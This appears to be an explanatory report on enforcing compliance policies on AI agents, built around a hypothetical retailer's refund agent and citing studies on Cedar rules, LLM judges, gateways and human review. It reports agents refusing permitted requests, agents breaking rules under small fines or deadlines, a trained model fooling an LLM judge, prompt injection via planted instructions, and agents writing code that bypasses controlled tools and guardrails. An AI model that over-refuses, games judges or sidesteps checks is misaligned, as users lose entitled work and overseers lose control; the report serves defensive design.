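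Other mistakes are valid code. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the written requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the code below it tests for amounts `< 500`. It would refuse a refund of exactly $500. Tests at and around the limit catch this kind of slip, so the officer writes down the expected answers before anyone runs the code:

| Refund request | Expected decision |
|---|---|
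| 200.00 euros, no approval | Allow |
| 200.01 euros, no approval | Deny |
| 250 euros, manager approved 250 | Allow |
| 2,500 euros, manager approved 250 | Deny |
| Second payment of 175 euros on one order, no approval | Deny |
| 250 euros, approval system unavailable | Deny |
| 150 pounds | Deny |

### Rules that depend on the agent's path

Checking the email rule requires knowing which accounts the agent opened earlier, but the request to send the email doesn't include that information, and Cedar doesn't store earlier requests. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) calls Cedar "stateless by design" and lists rules about the order of actions as future work. The retailer has to keep the list of opened accounts outside Cedar and supply it with each request.

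Kaptein and colleagues give a general account of such rules. They define a policy as a function with four inputs and one output:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

- A is the agent, including its registered purpose, owner and tools.
- P is the agent's path so far on this task.
- s\* is the action it proposes, with the inputs but not the result, which doesn't exist yet.
- Σ is information the organisation shares across all its agents, such as which of them have read documents about a confidential deal.

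The function outputs the probability that the action would violate the policy. It must be deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same score, so that an auditor can reproduce any past decision.

Ordinary access permissions are a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. The score is 0 if that type is on the agent's list and 1 if it isn't. The retailer's agent may read accounts and send email, so both actions score 0. An email that passes on another customer's details therefore gets the same score as an ordinary reply. Only a function that includes the path can reliably block the leak and allow the reply.

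Instructions in the agent's prompt make a bad action less likely, but they don't evaluate or prevent it, so they are not policies in this sense.

Kaptein and colleagues give several example policies, including these:

| Policy | Score | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Operating hours | 1 outside permitted hours | A |
| Step limit | Rises steadily with each step, reaching 1 at the maximum | P |
| Approval before external actions | 1 if a high-risk agent proposes an external action and the path contains no human approval | A, P, s\* |
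| Data leaving the organisation | For an external action, the highest sensitivity level read so far divided by the top of the scale | P, s\*, Σ |
| Information barrier | 1 if the agent has read one side's data and the action involves the other side | A, P, s\*, Σ |

The policy on data leaving the organisation would work poorly for the retailer. If customer accounts had sensitivity 3 on a scale up to 4, every reply sent after reading an account would score 0.75, whether it went to the right customer or the wrong one. The Cedar rule works better because it compares the people involved.

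The platform can check a path without rereading it at every step by keeping a short summary for each task and updating it after each call. The summary can include details such as the accounts opened, whether a manager has approved anything, and the number of steps.

The paper is conceptual, but others have tested rules of this kind. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a Google system that writes a policy for each task as a pattern of permitted tool calls. For the request "refund the person who sent me money last week", the agent must first list the transactions. It may then send money only to someone on that list, and only an amount that appears there. To measure security, the researchers assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether each policy still allowed an attack. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on one benchmark and 62–85% on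 another with longer tasks. On the second benchmark, simple lists of allowed tools stopped about half as many. Agents completed nearly as many tasks with the policies as without them.

Most rules, however, can be checked without looking at the path. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) reviewed the written requirements in three benchmarks, for an airline's customer service, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant. Fixed checks could enforce 93 of the requirements, and only five of those 93 required tracking the order of actions or the flow of information. The medical policy was synthetic, and company policies may differ. Still, the retailer should write the simple checks first and save path rules for the few harms that need them, such as the misdirected email.

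### Combining the scores of many rules

Several policies usually apply to the same action. Kaptein and colleagues combine their scores with this formula:

v = 1 − Π(1 − π)

For each policy, 1 − π is the probability that the action doesn't violate it. Multiplying these gives the probability that the action violates none of them, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the probability of at least one violation.

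Suppose twenty policies each give the refund for a cracked kettle a score of 0.03:

v = 1 − 0.97^20 = 1 − 0.54 = 0.46

If the retailer blocks everything above 0.4, it blocks this refund, even though the refund scored no higher than 0.03 on any single policy. With five such policies, v would be only 0.14. The paper contradicts itself by first stating that v "does not grow artificially" with the number of policies, then listing this effect among its open problems.

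The formula also assumes that violations are independent, but violations of policies that respond to the same feature of an action are not. The chance of at least one violation would be 0.03 if all twenty always occurred together and 0.60 if no two ever did. The retailer has no evidence about where in this range the actual chance falls.

No one has shown that the scores are probabilities. If they are, about three in every hundred actions with a score of 0.03 should turn out to be violations, and checking this would take a large set of past actions that people have labelled. Kyvvu's product currently treats its scores as indicators of severity, and multiplying severity ratings together doesn't produce a probability.

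Until someone calibrates the scores, the retailer should avoid this problem by blocking only on yes-or-no rules and using graded scores to decide what a person looks at first. Kaptein and colleagues expect most useful policies to be yes-or-no rules. If every score is 0 or 1, the formula gives 1 whenever any policy does, just as one `forbid` overrides every `permit` in Cedar.

### Fixed rules and rules judged by a language model

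Hong and colleagues found that fixed checks probably couldn't enforce about a quarter of the requirements they studied. These concerned the agent's tone, unsupported statements, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. One airline rule, for example, forbids the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A company can give such a rule to a second language model and ask it whether the agent complied.

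Fixed rules give more repeatable verdicts than language models do. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) asked five models to judge whether recordings of agents' actions were safe or unsafe under a safety policy. When they repeated the same request with the models' randomness setting at zero, 0.7% to 6.8% of verdict pairs disagreed. Rewording the policy in ways that three annotators agreed had not changed its meaning flipped up to 9.1% more verdicts. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy often did the most damage.

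The most capable model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no additional verdict flips from rewording, but 6.3% of its repeated verdicts still disagreed. At that rate, judging each of the invented agent's 50,000 daily calls twice would produce about 3,150 disagreements a day. The retailer's figure would probably be lower, because the test deliberately included many ambiguous cases.

Language models cover vague terms better, in that they can at least return an answer, but the answer may be wrong. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared several automatic evaluators of customer-service agents. On policy compliance, their agreement scores ranged from 0.595 to 0.672, while calling every case compliant scored 0.688. One of the strongest models fell to 0.460 when it also received the policy document. The human annotators agreed with each other only 65% to 74% of the time, so much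 of the difficulty lies in the rules themselves. The study recommends turning each clause into a check on individual events and separating the parts that remain open to interpretation.

With a fixed rule, an auditor can rerun last month's decision and point to the line that produced it. When a language model is the judge, its verdict comes with an explanation in prose, and a rerun may give a different verdict. Model judges can also be fooled systematically. *PROBE* (2026) describes training a model to provoke rule violations in other agents, with a language model as the judge for some rules. For a rule against changing records without confirmation, the judge's count of violations rose from 133 to 302 during one training run, while a fixed check confirmed none of them. The trained model had apparently learned to produce conversations that misled the judge. Fixed checks can also miss real violations,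 according to the paper.

A combination often works better than either alone. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a system for reviewing contracts, uses a language model only to extract facts, then applies fixed logic to them. In a test, 97.0% of its decisions were the same in all ten runs. The retailer could ask a model one narrow question, "Did the customer ask for compensation in this message?", store the answer, and use a fixed rule to refuse compensation unless the answer is yes. An auditor could then rerun the rule exactly and would only need to check whether the stored answer was right.

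The other option is to reword the rule. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking compensation until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". Software can check that perfectly, but a customer who writes "I'd like something for my trouble" would get nothing.

### How well language models translate policy into code

Few compliance officers write rules in Cedar, so vendors offer tools that translate plain-language rules into it. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service that does this and applies the resulting rules to agents' tool calls. According to AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the translation tool now also supports Dogwood, an open-source language for rules about sequence, prerequisites and cumulative effects. A cumulative rule might limit the total refunds on a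 purchase.

Published error rates for translating written rules into code are still high. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) had Anthropic's Claude translate 372 written access rules into Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine. A translation counted as correct if it compiled, passed a style check, allowed a request it should allow and denied one it should deny. With a single prompt, 15.3% of translations were correct. The share rose to 50.3% with a staged process that first extracted who may do what to which resource, and later sent errors back to the model for repair.

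Much of that gap comes from rules that the single prompt didn't translate at all, since it produced code for only 77 of the 372. On those 77, the single prompt got 74.0% right and the staged process 90.9%. The mistakes in the single-prompt translations are more worrying than the totals, because the code often looks fine:

- The translation of a prohibition contains no active `deny` rule. This happened with five of eight prohibitions.
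- A condition disappears, so "their own records" becomes all records. Three of five ownership conditions went missing.
- "The assigned nurse" becomes any nurse.
- The code has no default answer, so an unexpected request may get through.

The staged process fixed all the missing ownership conditions and all but one of the prohibitions, though the samples were very small. It produces the code and its tests from the same extracted parts. If the model misreads "above 200" as "above 2,000" during extraction, both will contain the wrong number and the tests won't catch the error.

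The choice of denominator can make results look much better. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, reported that 95.3% of policies compiled and 82.2% passed a test with a request they should allow. The 95.3% is a share of the 389 statements that the system accepted out of 485, and the 82.2% is a share of the 371 that compiled. Of all 485 statements, 63% passed the test. A buyer should ask a vendor what happened to the rules its translator rejected.

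Valid code can still make wrong decisions. Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reparo*, generated access policies for 228 software projects from their code, comments and documentation, and had different models write the tests. After automatic repair, at least 99% of the policies were valid. Their decisions matched the tests in 98.2–99.6% of cases for the policy language OpenFGA, 82.0–86.5% for Cedar and 76.3–80.2% for Rego. Some mismatches probably come from faulty tests, since human reviewers confirmed 91.5–96.9% of a sample of tests as correct. The projects' own policies, written by people, were valid less often, with 40.6–55.7% failing their language's validator.

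Translation can also make rules too strict. Mondl and colleagues translated an 88-rule medical policy into Cedar, using one model to write the rules, a program to catch contradictions and rules with no effect, and other models to compare the result with the original text. They then replayed 300 recorded runs of ordinary tasks by an agent that already had hand-written checks for 23 of the rules. The new policies blocked 167 runs, including 85 of the 86 in which the agent tried to write data. They present this as evidence of wider coverage, which it may be, but a hospital could hardly use an assistant that fails almost every time it tries to update a record. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before writing. A live agent might have done so after a refusal, but a replay can't show that, and the researchers did not measure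 how many tasks agents could still complete.

A language model can write a first draft of the retailer's code, but a person should write the expected decisions from the original sentence, without looking at the code. Keeping each rule next to the sentence it came from also helps. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) does this with an intermediate format between the text and the final code. The format lets an auditor trace every rule back to its source, though it doesn't make the model more accurate.

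### Templates, conflicts and versions

Many rules follow a few common patterns, and the officer doesn't need a translator for those. Kaptein and colleagues propose a library of templates for approvals, data sensitivity, information barriers and step limits. The officer would choose "actions of type X above amount Y need approval from Z" and fill in the refund tool, 200 euros and the shift manager. An engineer tests the template's code once for all the rules built from it. The officer can still enter the wrong number, so each rule needs its own boundary tests.

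As rules accumulate, some will conflict. The marketing team might allow refunds of up to 300 euros during a sale while the finance team forbids anything above 200 without approval. In Cedar, the `forbid` rule wins regardless of the order of the rules. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues rank deny above review and review above allow, and send any action that matches no rule to a person. Both methods settle the conflict safely but without notifying anyone. The sale may be over before marketing learns that its rule never worked, so the platform should also report rules that others always override.

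A company with several branches has to decide who may change a central rule. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes a system in which local settings can tighten central risk settings but never loosen them. If the retailer applied this to refunds, its Vienna branch could lower the limit to 100 euros but couldn't raise it to 300. The drawback is that even a sensible local exception needs a change to the central rule.

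Rules change, so an auditor who asks about a refund from March needs the rules that applied then. The retailer can keep its policies in the version-control software that programmers use for code, with a record of who changed each line and who approved the change. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also store a hash of the whole policy set with every decision, so anyone can later rerun the decision under the right version.

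The same records help test a new version before it takes effect. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend comparing the two versions' decisions as well as their text, by running old cases through both and listing those that come out differently. Suppose the retailer's first rule applied the limit to each payment, and the officer now wants to apply it to each order. Running last month's refunds through both versions might show that 120 would newly need approval and none would stop needing it. The officer reads the 120 and finds that most went to customers who returned several items from one large order. That may be a reason to raise the limit for such orders, which the officer can do before the new rule delays any refunds.

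### Trial runs that only flag

Old cases can't show every effect of a new policy, because customers and products change. Kaptein and colleagues therefore recommend running the policy in a flag-only mode first, in which the platform records the policy's decisions but doesn't act on them. This matters because, in their design, a policy change reaches every agent at once, including any mistake in it. AWS offers the same choice as two settings, LOG_ONLY and ENFORCE.

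A trial also misses some problems. The retailer doesn't learn how the agent would respond to a refusal, because the agent never receives one. It might ask a manager for approval, as intended, or promise the customer a refund that it can't pay. Rare violations may not occur during the trial. While the new rule only flags violations, the harmful actions it would have stopped still go ahead, so the retailer should keep enforcing the old refund limit until the new one has passed its trial.

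## Enforcing controls before release and during operation

Once the refund rule has passed its trial, the hypothetical retailer can enforce it both when someone tries to release a new version of the agent and each time the running agent tries to pay a refund.

### Release gates

A release gate is a deployment step that blocks a system from going into operation until its record is complete. For the retailer's agent, the gate might require a named owner, test results for this exact version, the compliance officer's approval and a plan for returning to the previous version. If a developer adds a tool for assessing credit, the agent's hash no longer matches the approved one, and the gate blocks the release until the officer reviews the change.

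The gate should require particular documents, not a minimum number of them. In the system that Mohsenzadegan and colleagues built, ten weak documents can't make up for a missing change approval. Even a release with an approved change ticket, test results and a rollback plan goes to a person, because complete paperwork doesn't show that anyone has accepted responsibility for the release. When they switched off the evidence check in a simulation, the share of cases that the system wrongly allowed rose from zero to 29%. A large effect was to be expected, because they had designed many of the simulated cases around missing or outdated evidence.

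Rules also need to be checked before they are enforced. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, used a language model to turn written policies into checks on tool calls, then looked for rules that couldn't work. One retail policy required the agent to authenticate the customer first. The model's version blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools needed for it, so the agent could never have authenticated a customer or used any tool. For an airline's policy, 29 of the 79 candidate rules had structural faults. Simple comparisons with the list of tools were enough to find all 29, without another model.

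Those comparisons can't detect a rule that runs as written but misstates the policy. A telecoms policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the resulting rule forbade payment requests for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations, in which the rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

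A gate acts only on changes that pass through it, so if staff can edit the agent's instructions on an admin page, they can change the running agent without a release. Quadri treats such edits after approval as a distinct threat and detects them by comparing hashes, as the retailer's nightly check does. A gate also can't evaluate refunds that customers request after release, so the running agent needs separate checks.

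### Seven places to stop one refund

Suppose a customer writes that a 350-euro coffee machine arrived broken, asks for a full refund and falsely adds that a manager has already approved it. Based on this claim, the agent's language model proposes the full refund, although refunds above 200 euros need approval. Companies try to control agents in seven places between the customer's message and the payment. Six of them can be enforcement points, which are places where software can stop an action before it takes effect.

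| Place | Information available there | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Instructions, ticket, earlier results | Nothing | Any refund the model proposes anyway |
| Model endpoint | All text sent to the model, and its reply | Use of an unapproved model; a reply with a forbidden call | Traffic to other suppliers or accounts |
| Guardrail | The text or call it checks | Content that resembles an attack or a leak | False claims in ordinary wording |
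| Agent framework | Tool, inputs and the path so far | Any call that the framework makes | Agents that lack the check |
| Tool gateway | Tool, inputs and the caller's verified identity | Any call routed through it | Tools that the agent reaches another way |
| Identity system | Who is asking, and for which tool | All use of a tool | The amount; credentials still valid from earlier tasks |
| Refund system | Order, price, earlier refunds and caller | Any refund | Whether the machine is really broken |

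The model reads the 200-euro rule in its prompt alongside the customer's claim of approval, and no software checks the 350 euros against the 200-euro limit. An instruction in a prompt shares one stream of text with user input, retrieved documents and possibly an attacker's words. Microsoft gives this as a reason for its Agent Control Specification, an open format for rules on agents.

The model endpoint is the address where the agent's software sends text and receives the model's replies. A check there could hold back any reply that proposes a refund above 200 euros. But unless the check was connected to the approval system, the only evidence of approval would be the customer's claim.

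Microsoft's *The Governance Layer Every Enterprise AI Agent Needs* describes guardrails on the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. A guardrail would probably let this ticket through because it contains an ordinary false statement and nothing that resembles an attack. Classifiers also often examine text without information about which tool the agent is about to use.

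The agent framework is the software library that runs the agent and passes the model's requests to the tools. A check there has access to the refund amount and the agent's path, so it can query the approval system and stop the refund, but someone has to write that check first. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) traced the code of OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, and three related systems, and found no check that compared a tool call with the user's permissions or with the source of the text that led to the call. A company with agents in three frameworks may also have to write each rule three times.

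The tool gateway is a separate service between the agent and its tools. It applies the retailer's Cedar rule to the proposed refund, finds no approval in the approval system and blocks the refund. The customer's claim has no effect, because the rule doesn't use it.

The identity system issues the credentials that let the agent use its tools. It can't stop this refund, because the agent is allowed to pay refunds and the credential doesn't depend on the amount. In Quadri's system, the user behind each call must also have a role that permits the tool. The identity system is most useful in an emergency, when withdrawing one credential can stop all the agent's refunds.

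The refund system receives requests from agents, staff and other software, so a limit there applies even to an agent that nobody registered. It's the best place for a simple limit, if the retailer can change the refund system. But it has no record of which accounts the agent opened, so the rule against emailing one customer's data to another belongs in the gateway or the framework.

### What an instruction in a prompt achieves

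Instructions do reduce violations. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) sent an agent running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 requests designed to produce policy violations. Without the policy in its prompt, the agent made a tool call that violated the policy in 98.5% of these cases, as one would expect. With the policy, the share fell to 14.8%, but the agent also refused 8.8% of legitimate requests. The retailer's violation rate should be lower, because most of its customers aren't trying to provoke a violation.

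A stronger model wouldn't remove all the violations, because some rules depend on facts that the model never receives. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested such cases. Adding the policy to the prompt cut violations in risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%, with individual models ranging from 25% to 85%. The coffee machine refund is similar, since the model has no access to the approval system's records.

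Models also break rules that they mention in their own answers. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as a purchasing assistant in a simulated company's chat. The prompt included an instruction to keep costs down and a state environmental regulation on purchases over $1,000. The assistant had to recommend one of five vendors for toner cartridges. Three vendors without an environmental certificate charged $2,800 to $3,100 and delivered within three days. The two certified vendors charged $5,200 and $5,800 and took at least a week. The researchers varied the wording of the regulation and the information about fines, and ran each combination 25 times.

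The least compliant model recommended a certified vendor in 43.5% of trials and the most compliant in 89.5%. These averages make the models look worse than they were, because some prompts mentioned a regulation without explaining what it required and others described certified vendors as optional. When the prompt plainly required a certified vendor and didn't mention a fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time.

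Some models complied less often when the prompt described a small fine and an unlikely audit. The fine was $2,400, exactly the price difference between the cheapest certified vendor and the cheapest uncertified one. If the chance of an audit were one in ten, breaking the rule would save $2,400 and carry an expected fine of $240. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for its Gemma 4 31B. Gemini 3 Flash returned to 100% when the fine was large and an audit was likely.

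Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of day-care centres, where parents came late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price. The researchers describe the effect as common to all twelve models, but with the plainly worded rule, five models stayed at 100% after the small fine appeared, and drops of a few points in some others could be chance.

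Deadlines reduced compliance more. When the prompt stated the regulation vaguely, mentioned a small fine and included an employee's plea of urgency, no model complied more than 9% of the time. Adding an instruction to follow all laws regardless of the user's request raised Qwen 3.5 Flash's compliance to 100%, but the other eleven models reached at most 45%.

Ten of the models have openly available weights, and the other two are Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. None is among the strongest models of late 2026, which may well comply more often. The assistants also only recommended vendors and could not buy anything. Still, a company can see the advantage of a fixed check without knowing the exact rates. A purchasing system that rejects uncertified vendors for orders over $1,000 does so whether or not the prompt mentions a fine or a deadline.

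### Checking before an action or afterwards

A check before each refund can prevent an overpayment that a log review could only find later. Suppose a faulty update makes the example agent overpay by 150 euros on 1% of its 5,000 daily tasks. If the officer reads the report the next morning, the agent will already have made 50 overpayments, worth 7,500 euros in total.

In LOG_ONLY, the trial mode in AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration*, the retailer's rule logs actions but doesn't block them. If a team forgets to switch to ENFORCE after a trial, the rule will still block nothing.

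Checking afterwards is still useful for violations that no rule anticipated. In Okamoto and colleagues' experiments, 96% of the 6,743 non-compliant answers mentioned the regulation, so a reviewer could have found most of the violations. Mistral Small, one of the more compliant models, had the highest share of non-compliant answers that didn't mention it, at 7.4%.

A false alarm also does less harm when it is only logged than when it blocks a payment. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites an offline replay in which general-purpose monitors flagged about 70% of attacks on two benchmarks, but also 29.3% of harmless runs on one of them. A monitor that blocked tasks at that rate would stop nearly 1,500 of the retailer's tasks a day. It might still be useful for choosing which tasks someone should read.

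### Passing, steering and blocking

A check that runs before an agent acts can allow the action (perhaps logging a warning), block it, or steer the agent towards something permitted. Microsoft's specification has four verdicts: allow, warn, deny, and escalate to a person. The software can also remove sensitive text.

Steering often means blocking an action and telling the agent why. In NOMOS, a blocked call returns an error that names the rule and quotes the clause it comes from. The retailer's agent would learn that refunds above 200 euros need approval and could ask the shift manager, instead of telling the customer that the refund had failed.

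*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tests agents on a refund policy. The agent must offer the customer a service extension, then a credit, and may pay a refund of up to $500 only if the customer declines both. The agents retrieved the policy in every trial, yet some described the extension to the customer without calling the tool that records the offer. A guard that requires a recorded offer would block the refund, and a clear error message could direct the agent to the missing step.

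Buyers should check which of a product's responses stop an action. Shang and colleagues trained a small language model as a guard with five levels of response: pass, monitor, verify, modify and block. In their main test, only "block" stopped a call. The guard gave 96.8% of violating calls a response of "verify" or stronger, but at least one violating call still went through in 8.2% of the cases designed to produce violations.

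### What enforcement systems achieve in tests

AgentSpec and Progent, both from 2025, are early examples of systems that check an agent's actions against explicit rules. AgentSpec gives developers a small language for writing these rules. A language model has also used it to write rules for embodied agents, which act in physical or simulated surroundings. Yu and colleagues report that about 96% of what those rules flagged was a real risk, but that the rules missed 29% of the risks.

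Progent restricts which tools an agent may call and with which inputs. Its developers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions planted in material it reads. According to a summary by Yu and colleagues, hand-written rules reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to zero. Rules that a language model wrote for each request reduced it to 1.0%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 79.4% to 76.3%.

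Yu and colleagues then compared Progent's automatic version with NOMOS on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They also tested NOMOS on customer-service tasks for an airline and a retailer. All the agents in the table ran on Gemma 4 26B, a small open-weight model.

| System and tasks | Measure of harm | Harm without and with the system | Tasks completed without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, banking | Successful attacks | 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% |
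| NOMOS, banking | Successful attacks | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| NOMOS, airline | Changes that broke the policy | 66.3% → 2.6% | 39.2% → 47.6% |
| NOMOS, retail | Changes that broke the policy | 30.8% → 6.9% | 52.4% → 50.2% |

On the banking tasks, the two systems differed mainly in where their rules came from. Progent derives its rules from the user's request, but a request to pay a bill "like last month" doesn't name an account, so those rules can't distinguish the right account from an attacker's. NOMOS enforced a standing policy that permits payments only to accounts that the user has named or paid before. For the same reason, the retailer should derive its rules from its manual rather than from each ticket.

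The comparison may make NOMOS look better than it is, because its developers wrote the banking policy and revised it once after seeing its effect on ordinary tasks. Also, only 16 ordinary tasks were tested, so the eight-point gap between the two systems' completion rates could be chance.

On the airline tasks, enforcement appears to have helped the agent succeed. A forbidden cancellation fails the task anyway, and refusing it gives the agent another chance. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports the same benefit from short hand-written checks on tool inputs and database contents. The fall in airline violations is smaller under a looser reading of the policy. Many violations were changes made without the customer's confirmation. If one confirmation may cover several announced changes, the original violation rate is 36.8% rather than 66.3%. The agent also made only a third as many changes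 with NOMOS in place.

The loss of ordinary work can be much larger. On AgentDojo's tasks in the workplace chat tool Slack, 15 of 105 attacks got past an early version of the NOMOS rules. A repaired version stopped them all, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. Many of those tasks require the agent to act on names or addresses it finds while reading, and the repaired rule treats these like ones supplied by an attacker. The retailer can avoid this problem with refunds by always paying them to the card used for the purchase.

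When a rule is too vague for a fixed check, a language model can act as the guard instead. Shang and colleagues trained one that wrongly blocked 7.5% of legitimate cases and let violations through in 8.2% of hostile ones. Both error rates were slightly lower than those of Claude Sonnet 5 with the policy in its own prompt.

Enforcement also can't make an agent do what it is supposed to do. Siu and colleagues wrote 135 pairs of requests that were identical except for one fact, such as whether the system had verified the author of a memo. A model passed a pair only if it carried out the permitted request and refused the forbidden one. Ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, passed an average of 5.8% of the pairs without that fact and 49% with it. Blocking every forbidden call would raise the 49% only to 63%, because the models also failed to carry out 37% of the permitted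 requests. The most common reason they gave was that the data was sensitive. If the retailer's agent refuses a valid refund, the gateway has no record of it, because the agent never made a call.

### Failing closed

A system that fails closed blocks actions when the checking system is unavailable, and one that fails open lets them through. Suppose the retailer's gateway loses its connection to the approval system for half an hour. If it fails open, the agent can pay refunds of any size during that time. If it fails closed for every tool, about 100 tasks wait. The retailer can reduce this disruption by choosing for each tool whether it fails open or closed, so that refunds and emails stop while the agent can still read the returns policy.

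A governance platform also has to decide how to handle actions that no rule covers. When Mohsenzadegan and colleagues stopped their system from sending such actions to a person, it wrongly allowed 12.8% of their simulated cases. Platforms need to control retries as well. In NOMOS, a customer's confirmation is valid for only one attempt, so an agent whose payment fails has to ask again before retrying.

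A product can fail closed in one situation and open in another. According to *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, Microsoft's page about its Agent Governance Toolkit, the toolkit denies an action if an error occurs while evaluating the rules. But if a developer forgets to load any rules, the toolkit allows everything, and the dashboard can still show the agent as "governed". Microsoft recommends a strict mode that denies whatever the rules don't explicitly permit. The retailer can also attempt a 201-euro refund on a test order after each release and confirm that the software refuses it.

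### How much delay the checks add

Checking fixed rules adds very little delay. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports a median of 0.72 milliseconds per check, measured from the agent's side, with 32 agents running at once. Microsoft reports less than 0.1 milliseconds for its toolkit, but this covers only the evaluation of the rules. Microsoft expects each message exchange between agents on different machines to take 5 to 50 milliseconds, mostly for cryptographic checks and network traffic.

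Language models take much longer. In tests by Mohsenzadegan and colleagues, Cedar took 8.56 milliseconds per decision on average and Gemma 4 31B took 1.34 seconds, although the two ran in different environments. Checking all ten calls in one of the retailer's tasks would therefore add less than a tenth of a second with Cedar and about 13 seconds with Gemma. Yu and colleagues found that having a model read the whole conversation before each change made their simulations take 74% longer. Because of these delays, the retailer should use model-based checks on only a few kinds of call.

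### Two products

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy enforces rules at a tool gateway. The argument in AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* is that nobody can trust the language model's plan, so the check must sit outside both the agent and its tools. For the retailer's agent, it would work as follows:

1. The agent asks the gateway which tools it has. The gateway leaves out any tool that the rules would always deny, so the model never learns that it exists.
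2. The agent requests a refund. The gateway receives the amount from the agent and the user's identity from a signed token that the model can't alter.
3. Cedar checks the request against the retailer's rules.
4. The gateway passes permitted calls on to the refund system.

AWS also analyses the rules mathematically before they take effect. The analysis finds rules that can never allow anything and rules that cancel each other out, and it can show whether a new version allows more than the old one. It can't show that the rules match the retailer's manual. The model also chooses the refund amount, so a rule can cap it at 200 euros but can't determine whether 180 euros is the right amount for a scratched kettle. The rules apply only to calls that go through the gateway.

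Microsoft's toolkit usually runs closer to the agent. *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) describes it as free, open-source software that connects to the extension points of existing frameworks such as LangChain and CrewAI, without requiring the agent to be rewritten. A company can also deploy it as a separate container beside the agent. The toolkit accepts rules in Cedar, Rego or a simpler format. Other parts give agents verifiable identities, score their trustworthiness from 0 to 1,000 and shut them down in an emergency. The Agent Control Specification, added later, defines eight points for checks, from the agent's start-up to its shutdown.

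At launch, Microsoft called the toolkit the first to address all ten risks on a list of agent risks from OWASP, a software-security organisation. That claim is generous, because the list includes the hijacking of an agent's goals, and Microsoft acknowledges on its limitations page that the toolkit doesn't detect hidden instructions that corrupt an agent's reasoning. The toolkit also doesn't recognise a harmful sequence of permitted actions. The new specification lets rules take earlier steps into account, but, as with Cedar, other software has to supply those steps with each request.

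The most important difference for the retailer is how easily someone can leave out the check. A developer who builds a second agent may forget to connect the toolkit to it. With a gateway, the retailer can set the refund system to accept agents' requests only from that gateway, so an agent that bypasses the gateway can't pay refunds.

### Agents that can run their own code

Checks on tools work only if the agent acts through those tools, and an agent that can write and run code may bypass them. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent that writes its own function for sending email, so its messages no longer pass through the company's controlled email tool. An agent may do this without bad intentions, simply because it is the quickest way to finish the task. Guardrails inside the agent's own program are especially weak because code it writes may be able to change or skip them.

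The company can fix this by limiting what any code can reach. It can run the agent in an isolated environment whose only network connection leads to the gateway, and keep the refund system's credentials only in the gateway. Code in that environment can still add up an order, but it can't move money without going through the gateway. Microsoft's toolkit doesn't provide operating-system-level isolation, and Microsoft recommends combining the toolkit with containers and network rules.

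Kaptein and colleagues note that most agents now used in companies can't run code freely. The retailer's agent does all its work with five tools, so the retailer can avoid the problem by not letting it run code freely.

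## Deciding when a person or another AI must review an action

The gateway can refuse a 350-euro refund that nobody has approved, but someone still has to decide whether the customer should get the money. Kaptein and colleagues treat human approval as a step on the agent's path that can itself go wrong. The retailer therefore has to decide in advance which actions need approval, what the reviewer sees, how long the agent waits, and what an approval allows the agent to do afterwards.

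### Which actions need review

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that sends an action to a person when no rule blocks or allows it, as Mohsenzadegan and colleagues' system also does. The paper sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. The invented retailer's agent can look up an order without approval, because that changes nothing. A refund is hard to recover once the customer has the money, but a mistaken 15-euro refund does little damage. A refund above 200 euros goes to a person because a mistake would be both hard to undo and expensive.

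If 2% of the agent's 50,000 daily calls need approval, reviewers have to check 1,000 calls a day. At three minutes each, that takes 50 hours, a day's work for about seven full-time reviewers. The agent also runs at weekends, so the retailer would have to employ nine or ten.

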